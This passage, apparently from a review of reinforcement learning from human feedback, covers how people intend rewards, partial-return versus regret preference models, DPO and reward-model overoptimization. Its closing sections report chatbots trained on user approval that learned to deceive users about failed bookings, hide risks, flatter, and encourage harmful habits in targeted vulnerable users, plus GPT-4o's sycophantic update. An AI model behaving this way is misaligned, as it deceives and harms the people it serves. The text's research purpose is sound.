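A positive cycle shows that someone failed to set good incentives, but not that they meant to send a message. Randløv and Alstrøm intended their cyclist's reward as an incentive and still created a loop. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake. The volunteers might have made it too, and then failed to work out why the dog kept turning back.

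The three live studies make this less likely, because people could watch the loop happen and still didn't reduce the rewards. But they had at most 100 steps to notice it, and they knew nothing about how the learner worked. In Knox and Stone's longer maze sessions, most trainers of the most far-sighted robots did punish more than they rewarded, though many still left a loop. Thomaz's participants also changed their methods once they understood Sophie better. These results suggest that people start by using feedback to send messages and may move toward using it as an incentive if they have enough time and can see how the learner responds.

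People may also be giving incentives that would work on a real dog. Ho and colleagues' reward maximizers counted only feedback as reward and would walk any distance for a little more of it, whereas a real dog gets tired. If the effort of each step subtracted 0.2 from the dog's reward, the six steps of the loop would cancel the average gain of 1.20, and the dog would have no reason to repeat the loop. Ho and colleagues mention that a dog might dislike unnecessary steps, but leave such motives to future work.

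Effort can't easily explain the feedback from people who rewarded permitted places. They praised the dog in both directions along the path, so if each praise was worth 0.5, the effort penalty would have to be at least 0.5 a step to make shuttling back and forth pointless. With that penalty, praise wouldn't make a step forward worthwhile either. Nor does effort explain why people in the live studies kept rewarding a dog that was plainly not getting tired. But it could explain part of the result with separate dogs, where people had to guess what each dog was like.

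The task may also have encouraged people to use rewards and punishments as messages. Participants in the dog-training studies with a responsive learner knew that their bonus depended on how well the dog did on its own afterwards. Someone who expects to leave the dog alone has a reason to teach it what to do, and less reason to make it work for treats. A trainer who will always be there to give rewards might behave differently.

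### Why a message can teach more than a reward

Ho and colleagues argue in *Social is special*, the 2017 paper with the example of Allen and his mentor, that people have good reason to treat feedback as communication. They distinguish reward, which is what an experience feels like, from value, which is how much future reward an action leads to. Honey is a reward, and opening the jar has value because it leads to honey. Someone who has never found honey has to learn the value of each step by trial and error, but a teacher already knows which steps lead to it and could pass on that knowledge directly.

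Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys. If she only wants praise, she will share while he is watching and may stop when he leaves. If she takes the praise as information about the value of sharing, she may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, even though she can't yet see how. She could also come to enjoy sharing for its own sake, and so adopt one of her father's rewards. In either of the last two cases, she has a reason to continue without him, and she may find new ways to share that he never praised.

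These two kinds of learning resemble different ways machines interpret feedback. A learner that takes praise as information about value is close to TAMER or COACH, which treat feedback as a judgment of an action. A learner that works out what the teacher finds rewarding and pursues it is closer to one that infers a latent goal. Ho and colleagues think the two work together, because someone who learns that a step is valuable can then ask what makes it valuable.

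Incentives are also hard on the teacher, who has to find and block more positive cycles as a task gets longer. Ho and colleagues think this may be why biologists have found so few animals that teach one another with rewards and punishments, although animals learn well from rewards in their surroundings. Using feedback as a message avoids this problem but requires a learner that can work out what the teacher has in mind.

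This argument is about what would work best, which people don't always do. Adopting someone else's rewards is also risky, because that person may enjoy things that are bad for the learner. Ho and colleagues accept this and suggest that people should adopt rewards mainly from those they have reason to trust, such as parents.

Some evidence about learners does support the argument. Ho and colleagues describe earlier studies by Meyer and others of how people react to praise and criticism of their work. People who thought the teacher didn't know how able they were took praise as good news and criticism as bad news. The effect reversed when people thought the teacher did know. Someone who gets warm praise from a teacher who knows them well may infer that the teacher expected very little. A learner that only added up praise would react the same way in both cases.

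Brain imaging seems to be evidence against this, since praise and smiles activate some of the same areas as food and money. Ho and colleagues reply that a person may first interpret praise and then represent what they have learned as a reward. On that view, the overlap reflects how the brain stores the result of the interpretation and doesn't show how the person reached it. The researchers add that feedback's roles as a reward and as a signal can depend on each other. Praise may work as a sign for "correct" partly because it is pleasant, and few people would use an electric shock to mean "well done".

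### Punishment as a message

If a punishment works only as an incentive, it has to impose a loss on the person. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, tested whether people see punishment that way in four experiments. People expected a punishment that imposed no loss but had a clear message to be as effective as one that imposed a loss, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for a message in a punishment and expected the offender to learn more from it when its message was easy to work out.

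These results show what people expect punishment to do, which is what matters for interpreting a trainer's signals. They don't show that punishing someone without taking anything from them changes behavior as well as a fine would. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback* (Sarin and Cushman, 2023) reviews related studies of how people choose punishments. People often pick the one that conveys the right message even if it is milder, and may not punish at all if the offender would probably misunderstand. People also report feeling satisfied only when the offender shows that they understood the message. Someone who only wanted offenders to lose something would not need that acknowledgment.

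### Feedback aimed at what the learner believes

Sarin and Cushman then tested how teachers decide what feedback to give. They recruited 245 people online, 243 of whom completed the study, and showed them 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape, color and pattern. One object, the target, was worth 100 points and every other object was worth 1. Teachers knew which object was the target but could only rate a learner's choices on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The researchers had programmed the learner's choices in advance.

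The learner's first choice had nothing in common with the target. Its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and color. Its fourth choice again matched the target in exactly two features, but which two depended on the group:

| Features matching the target in the fourth choice | Average rating, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Shape, right twice before, and pattern, which was new | −0.27 |
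| Color, right once before, and pattern, which was new | −0.93 |
| Tone and pattern, both new | −1.32 |

All three objects were worth 1 point and were equally close to the target, so a teacher who reported either measure would have given the three learners the same rating. Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers were responding to what the learner seemed to believe. A learner that kept the right shape seemed to have understood the earlier feedback, but one that dropped both shape and color did not.

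Teachers gave the worst rating to the learner that found two new features, although in principle it deserved the most encouragement, because it would have learned the most from praise. Sarin and Cushman think the teachers wanted to make sure the learner had grasped one thing before it moved on to another, since they couldn't see what it had concluded. However, the first learner always kept its shape and the second always kept its color, so some of the difference between them may only reflect that people think shape matters more.

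If an object with the right tone and pattern got a poor rating, a machine that treated these ratings as fixed labels would wrongly lower the value it assigned to both features. To interpret the rating correctly, it would have to consider its earlier choices and what the teacher was likely to infer from them.

### What would settle the question

The evidence favors the view that people usually intend rewards and punishments as messages rather than incentives, at least in the kinds of tasks studied so far. Most participants were online workers who spent a short time with a virtual dog on nine tiles or with a set of colored shapes. Cushman co-wrote all five papers by Ho, Sarin and their colleagues, so tests by other groups would add more than another study of the same kind. Ho and colleagues didn't test how people teach a learner they know is a robot or an AI system. Someone who rates a chatbot's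 reply may just be pleased or annoyed with it, and may not be trying to teach the chatbot anything.

Researchers could test this directly by telling some trainers that the learner maximizes reward, showing them a dog repeating a loop of actions to collect more of it, and then having them train one. If these trainers set incentives that worked, that would suggest people use rewards as messages out of habit and can stop once they know how the learner works. If they still praised every correct step, designers would have a stronger reason to adapt the learner to people. Giving the dog a visible penalty for each step would show whether trainers had been relying on it to get tired.

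Trainers could also use a signal with no reward value, such as a blue light for one answer and a yellow light for another. If feedback is mainly a message, people should use the lights much as they use treats and scolding. Ho and colleagues want models that predict feedback in more detail. Researchers could fit several such models to the first half of each person's training session and see which best predicts the second half. The candidates would include "correct step", "permitted place", "better than before" and "incentive for a dog that dislikes walking". Different people may well need different models.

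## What people compare when they choose between two behaviors

Most feedback to language models comes as comparisons, so people don't have to choose a number. But the designer still has to decide what a choice means. Someone who picks a clip of a dog walking toward a house may like what happened in the clip, the decisions the dog made, or what the dog seems likely to do next.

### Adding up the rewards in a clip

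Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) set the pattern that most later systems follow in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of a task, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips. The contractors could pick either clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them. Each comparison took them three to five seconds on average.

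The learner kept practicing while the contractors compared clips, and the system chose pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. To fit the reward model to the contractors' choices, it added up the predicted rewards in each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assumed that

P(person picks clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the Boltzmann rule with β set to 1, and the expression on the right is the *logistic* function of R₁ − R₂. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person will choose it. If the total is higher by 4, the chance is 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

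Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. Each choice adds a penalty, called the *loss*, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the model gave clip 1 a 73% chance, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if the person picks clip 2. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, so their model never gave any choice a probability above 95%.

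About an hour of such feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand. The sum of rewards within a clip is its *partial return*. It doesn't account for where the clip began or what happens after it ends. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their clips generally began in different states, which makes the choices harder to interpret.

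### Judging the decisions in a clip

Suppose a learner loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts that people will pick each one half the time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use an example like this to propose that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the learner's decisions fell short of the best ones available.

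When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a clip is

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

where V\* is the return to expect from a state if the learner behaves as well as possible from there on. Say that both clips begin five steps from the goal, so V\*(start) is −5. Two steps toward the goal leave three to go, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Two steps away leave seven to go, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Each wrong step costs 2 points, one for the step itself and one for undoing it. The regret model applies the logistic function to the difference in regret, so it predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

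In another of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car loses reward during its clip, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first.

The two models also differ when chance affects the outcome. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. To handle such cases, Knox and colleagues define regret as the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over the steps in the clip, where Q\* is the action value under the best policy. Each term is the negative of the advantage under the best policy, and luck doesn't affect it.

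The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. V\*(end) is then 0 and V\*(start) is the same for both clips, so they differ only in their partial returns.

### What the 2022 experiments found

Knox and colleagues first asked whether unlimited choices of each kind would reveal what the learner should do, and proved that regret-based choices would. Only clips made up entirely of optimal decisions have zero regret, so those clips tie for first place. Together they show which actions are optimal in every state, so any reward function that reproduces all the choices must have the same optimal policies as the true one. Researchers call a model of choice *identifiable* if unlimited choices reveal the optimal policies in this way.

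The partial return model lacks this property in three situations, one of which involves a gamble. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one is equally likely to give 11 or −10. The risky action is better because its average reward is 0.5. If winning gives 9 instead, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe action is better. A person who compares outcomes without mistakes will rank winning first, safety second and losing third in both cases, so their choices don't show which action to take. Occasional mistakes would help, because people make fewer of them when the difference between outcomes is larger.

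In tasks that can end early, the problem is that choices between equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step, because it changes both totals by the same amount. Yet changing the reward from −1 to +1 per step would make a learner avoid the goal instead of hurrying to it. The last problem arises when clips are one step long, because the discount factor then has no effect on partial return and the choices can't reveal how much later rewards should count.

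These results apply to ideal raters who follow one model and compare every possible pair of clips. To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues recruited online workers to judge clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van earned 50 points at its destination, lost 50 if it hit a sheep, and gained or lost small amounts for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. The researchers explained the scoring in dollars and let participants drive the van before judging clips. They designed the grid so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route. This made it a demanding test of the regret model's assumption that people recognize good decisions.

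The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices from 50 participants. A model that gives every choice a 50% chance has an average loss of 0.69. The partial return model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57, which means they gave a typical choice a probability of about 54% and 57% respectively. The regret model fitted better, but neither predicted people closely. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to where it had started.

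Knox and colleagues then fitted a reward function under each model and worked out the best policy for it. With roughly 18 to 90 human choices, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both models always did so, though the regret model's average return was nearly always higher. The researchers had collected some of the pairs only to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them. However, the participants had learned the reward function beforehand, unlike people who judge a chatbot.

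### When the reward model is really an advantage function

Systems built on the partial return model have nevertheless worked very well. Knox and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen even if people judge by regret. Both models score each step, add up the scores and apply the logistic function. If people choose by partial return, fitting the model recovers the reward. If they choose by regret, the same code recovers the advantage under the best policy, and the designer passes it to a reinforcement learning algorithm as if it were a reward. COACH also uses the advantage, but measures it against the learner's current behavior.

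With an exact advantage function, this mistake does no harm. Suppose the dog's owner wants it home quickly, so the true reward is −1 per step, and γ is 1. The advantage is 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back. A dog that adds up these numbers gets 0 for walking straight home and loses 2 on every round trip between tiles. In any task, optimal actions have an advantage of 0 and all other actions have a negative advantage. The highest total is therefore 0, and a learner gets it only by choosing an optimal action every time. The discount factor makes no difference, because the best possible future is always worth 0.

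This also follows from Ng and colleagues' theorem about safe extra rewards. The advantage equals the true reward plus a potential-based reward that uses V\* as the potential, at least when outcomes are certain. The advantage is easy to learn from because it immediately shows whether each action was right. In tests by Knox and colleagues, Q-learning learned faster from a fitted advantage function than from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had found that human comparisons sometimes trained a learner better than the true reward did. They suggested that the contractors' choices produced a better-shaped reward, as choices based on regret would.

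But a fitted advantage function has errors, and the constant that comparisons can't reveal is one of them. These three sets of scores predict the same choices between any two dog clips of equal length:

| Fitted scores | Step forward | Step back | Total for one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact advantage | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Exact advantage plus 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Exact advantage plus 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

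With the third set, a dog that maximizes its total score will go back and forth forever. A *greedy* dog, which takes the action with the highest score, walks home whichever set is used.

Knox and colleagues compared maximizing with greedy choice in 1,080 runs on small grids, using simulated choices based on regret. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, they could predict the better method from whether any loop had a positive total and whether the best policy finished the task. A loop with a positive total keeps a maximizer from finishing a task that it should finish. If every loop has a negative total, the maximizer will end even a task that it should continue.

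Designers can reduce this error by including clips that run past the end of the task, with every step after the end scored as 0. People then compare a clip in which the dog gets home and stays there with one in which it keeps walking, which helps to determine the constant. Greedy choice avoids the problem and needs no further reinforcement learning. But an advantage function, like TAMER's labels, ranks actions without representing the goal. Knox and colleagues accept that designers may still want a true reward function when the environment changes.

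### One reply at a time

In standard RLHF for language models, the reward model scores a finished reply. The language model writes the reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, but receives the score only at the last token, so the designers treat the whole reply as a single action that ends the task.

In a one-step task, the reward and the action value are the same number, as they are for TAMER. The advantage is that number minus the state value V, which is the same for both replies to a prompt and so cancels when they are compared. The trained model will therefore be the same whether designers call the fitted score a reward, an action value or an advantage.

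The difference matters if the conversation continues. Suppose a user sends a vague request, and a rater prefers a reply that asks what the user meant over one that guesses. If that preference reflects a reward for asking, an assistant that adds up rewards over a conversation could gain by asking one question after another. If it reflects regret, it means only that asking was the best move at that point, and the assistant should pick the highest-scoring reply at each turn without adding up the scores.

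Chat systems already choose in this second way. Knox and colleagues argue that this is the correct procedure under the regret model, but that the partial return model doesn't justify it, since rewards in a conversation should accumulate. Their argument is about consistency and doesn't show that chatbot raters actually judge by regret.

### Training without a separate reward model

If the fitted score is only a way of ranking replies, a designer may be able to do without a reward model. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the derivation. Standard RLHF maximizes reward minus a penalty for departing from a *reference model*, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt x and a reply y,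 the best policy is known exactly:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, not the rater's reliability, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The reward of a reply therefore depends on the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model. When we substitute this reward into the logistic formula for two replies to the same prompt, the Z(x) terms cancel, and the only unknowns left are the probabilities of the two replies. The designer then adjusts the language model until it predicts the raters' choices. With β at 1, a model that gives one reply twice its reference probability and the other half its reference probability predicts that raters will prefer the first 80% of the time.

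DPO keeps the assumption that people choose by the total reward of a reply. It also needs both replies to answer the same prompt, and it treats each reply as one action. Rafailov and colleagues removed the last of these assumptions by treating each token as an action. They found that

β log(π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s)

where s is the text so far, a is the next token, and V\* takes the penalty into account. The right-hand side is an advantage. Adding it up over a complete reply cancels all the values except V\* of the prompt, which is the same for both replies. DPO can therefore fit complete replies equally well whether raters judge by partial return or by regret. Rafailov and colleagues describe the language model as secretly a *Q-function*, meaning that its raw scores for the next token act as action values. Raters compare only whole replies, but the trained model's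 probabilities can still indicate which tokens helped.

This relies on the fact that adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, and that a finished reply has no future value. A robot's actions, by contrast, have uncertain results, and the clips people compare start in different places and stop partway. Hejna and colleagues designed *contrastive preference learning* for such tasks. It explicitly assumes that people choose by regret. If a policy is optimal apart from a controlled amount of randomness, the advantage of an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability, so the method can put the policy's own log-probabilities into the regret formula and train the policy directly. But it doesn't learn a reward function, so there is none to use instead if people in fact judge by partial return.

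### Which future the rater imagines

A rater who judges by regret needs some idea of the best possible behavior. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object in *SP3O* that people often don't know what that is. They assume instead that a rater adds up the rewards in a clip and then estimates how well the learner would do if it kept behaving as it does now. Someone watching a robot move toward a goal can make that estimate without knowing the best route.

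Suppose a clip shows the dog stepping from tile 1 to tile 2, and the rater knows that this dog usually turns back at tile 3. The step was optimal, so its regret is 0. A rater who considers what this dog will probably do next may still judge the step poorly.

Assmus and colleagues built a method on this assumption. It needs no reward model, allows for chance events and accepts clips with different starting points. It did better than DPO and two other methods in most of their tests on simulated robots and a language model, and its lead was larger on longer tasks. These results support the algorithm, but they don't show that people make such predictions.

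A rater's expectations can also make training dangerous. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of two paths, one of which is faster but takes more skill to survive. A rater who wrongly believes that the trained agent will act optimally may prefer the faster path. If the agent still lacks that skill after training, it will have learned to take a path it can't handle. Regret measured against perfect behavior can therefore accurately describe how people choose and still be a poor guide for training an imperfect learner.

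### Changing how people choose

A designer whose algorithm assumes that people choose in a particular way can also ask them to choose that way. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery van in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). All participants learned the van's reward function, so the researchers could calculate which clip each preference model favored.

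In one experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret but were not told to use it. In another, participants learned to judge clips by one of these measures and practiced with corrections. The researchers also tested whether this training carried over to a new task with a spaceship and different rewards. In a third experiment, the researchers changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for some participants and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for others.

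The table shows the share of choices that agreed with the intended model, first in the control group and then in the group that the researchers tried to influence:

| What changed | Toward partial return | Toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
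| Wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the figures had a large effect, but a designer can show them only if the reward function is already known. Training had a clear effect on the original task. On the new task, training toward regret had no effect, and participants trained this way reported more trouble concentrating than those trained toward partial return. Rewording the question moved people toward partial return but not toward regret. In a version of the task with tunnels that sent the van to a random place, the question about decision-making lowered agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though the drop wasn't statistically significant.

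In all four experiments in the table, people in the control groups, whom nobody had tried to influence, agreed more often with regret than with partial return. Participants trained on the original task also rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. But each group had only nine or ten people, except in the experiment with figures on the screen, which had about 40 per group. The tests also treated every choice as independent, although choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the results are less certain than their p-values suggest.

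Training people to follow a model doesn't remove the model's weaknesses. After training toward partial return, people's choices fit that model better, but the reward functions learned from those choices often produced poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that the data had too few clips in which the van finished early, which left the constant undetermined. Performance improved when they added 50 computer-labeled pairs of that kind.

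They also suggest collecting both kinds of choice on purpose. A person who judges outcomes can tell the learner that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and a person who judges decisions can tell it not to buy a ticket.

### People who rate language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), applies the regret reading to text. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, adds a term to DPO for how far the model that wrote a reply would later depart from the best policy. They trained two small language models on about 16,000 pairs of replies. On AlpacaEval 2, where another AI system judges replies, RePO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 23.9% with DPO to 36.6% for the smaller model,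 and from 32.9% to 55.1% for the larger.

These gains are weak evidence about how people choose. Kim and colleagues used synthetic comparisons, and AI systems judged the results. RePO also beat DPO on mathematics problems, where correct solutions counted as preferred without any human judgment. KTO, a rival method whose account of human choice comes from research on how people weigh gains and losses, beat RePO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

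Another problem is that raters may have different aims when they answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe studies by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed these would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm. Those raters were sending the system a message, like the trainers who praised a virtual dog for correct steps. Other raters may simply report which reply they like.

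In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert questions whether people have a stable preference to report, since the way options appear on a screen affects their choices and their preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and invites readers to say which is better. A regret model measures how far each poem falls short of an optimal reply, but it is hard to say what an optimal poem would be.

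A direct test would use conversations of several turns and change one thing at a time. The models make different predictions:

| Difference between the two options | Partial return | Regret | Prediction of the learner's current behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal reward so far, but better decisions leave one closer to the goal | No preference | Prefer the one closer to the goal | Prefer the one closer to the goal |
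| Same decisions, but one had better luck | Prefer the lucky one | No preference | Prefer the lucky one |
| Same events, but one learner is known to be more capable | No preference | No preference | Prefer the more capable learner |

For a chatbot, the first row could compare a tutor's hint with a remark that pleases the student just as much but teaches nothing. In the second, two assistants could make the same reasonable guess about what a user wants, but only one would turn out to be right. In the third, raters could read identical openings from two assistants after learning how well each usually finishes. The raters would first have to learn a scoring rule for whole conversations, as the delivery participants learned theirs in dollars, because otherwise nobody could calculate which option each model predicts they will choose. Researchers could also tell half the raters that their choices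 will train the assistant, to see whether people choose differently when they think they are teaching.

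## What strong optimization does to human feedback

In Knox and Stone's last maze experiment, the stronger optimizer reached the water less often because it was better at collecting praise. Language models now undergo far more optimization than any robot in those mazes. A capable system that learns to obtain approval might exploit errors in the reward model that stands in for people. It might also please or mislead the people who rate it, or change the process that produces the ratings. These failures need different remedies. For example, more data helps correct a reward model, but not if the system has already fooled the people who supply the data.

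### Exploiting errors in a reward model

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

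They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which a language model writes n replies and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point, they used the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for 10 replies and 5.9 for 1,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

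best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors offset that rise. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 replies, and returns to its starting level at d = 4, while the proxy score rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

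Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Larger language models did not overoptimize more than smaller ones. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, had the same effect on quality as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

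Simple random error can't explain why quality falls. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with scores measured from the average. The expected quality of a reply is then

proxy score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a reply with a score of 2 is on average only 1 better than usual. Replies with higher scores would still be better on average, but only by half the difference in score. But Gao and colleagues saw quality decline, so the proxies must have made errors of some other kind, such as badly overrating certain unusual replies.

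Bayes' rule gives the same formula for a learner that treats the score as evidence about quality. This learner has an advantage if it knows where the reward model is unreliable. Suppose a familiar reply scores 2 with noise variance equal to the quality variance, and a strange reply scores 3 with noise variance three times the quality variance. Their expected qualities are 1 and 0.75, so this learner picks the familiar reply, while a learner that maximizes the score picks the strange one. But an ordinary reward model outputs only the score, so the designer needs another way to estimate the noise.

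### Newer measurements

Methods without a separate reward model show the same decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The study used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for a bias toward long replies did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

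Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how much quality depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more optimization brings no further benefit and risks overoptimization. More data helps, but slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

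Aouad and colleagues proved this for a simplified model in which the qualities of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution. They also tested the dependence on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in peak quality with noise-free labels and about 95% with noisy ones. A formula with log M in place of its square root fitted nearly as well in some tests, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments involved choosing among existing replies instead of training a language model, and they used no human ratings.

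A more accurate judge can be a worse training target. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used the judges' choices to train story-writing models. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. On a fixed set of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference model. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

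The reference model in that study was trained on Reddit votes, and its ratings may not match what readers would think of the new stories. A different AI judge preferred the writers trained by verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories that one of these writers produced at its peak began with the same line. The study shows that accuracy on a fixed set of examples poorly predicts how reliable a judge will remain under optimization, but it doesn't show which kind of judge people should prefer.

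Further rounds of human feedback can slow overoptimization, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the one before. Each round also relies on people to recognize the behavior that the reward model scored incorrectly.

### Training on users' approval

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated what could happen if companies trained chatbots on these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers then trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations using KTO, a method that works with single ratings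 instead of comparisons.

They built four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points in all:

| Conversation | Why approval was a poor guide | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Users approved of support for harmful habits | To encourage the habits |
| Booking a ticket | Users couldn't see that the booking had failed | To claim success, or steer users away from booking |
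| Advice on a risky choice | Users who took the risk had a good time at first | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Users approved of agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the original model rarely showed it except when giving advice. All the users in these runs rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most rewarded sensible advice, and as few as 2% were susceptible, meaning they rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognize the susceptible users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving well with everyone else.

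Maximizing approval should produce a chatbot that encourages bad habits only in the 2% of users who approve of the encouragement. Encouraging everyone's bad habits would lose approval from the other 98%, and encouraging no one's would miss some approval from the 2%. Paid raters are harder to target this way because the system usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general.

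The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to replace an obvious lie with subtler steering. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored the same on these tests as the original.

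The researchers simulated all the users and wrote the susceptible ones to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how common such users are. It does show that training can affect them even if they are rare. A thumbs-up from a dependent user whom the chatbot has just encouraged to relapse is poor evidence that the reply was good, but an algorithm that treats approval as a reward to maximize gives it full weight.

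### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of this problem appeared in ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people were using it each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

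OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent information, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

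The checks before release had a similar weakness. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It did run a trial with a small group of users, which measured their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the model. Those users liked the update, and OpenAI released it. Because the trial measured approval, it was unlikely to reveal whether the model had become too good at winning approval.

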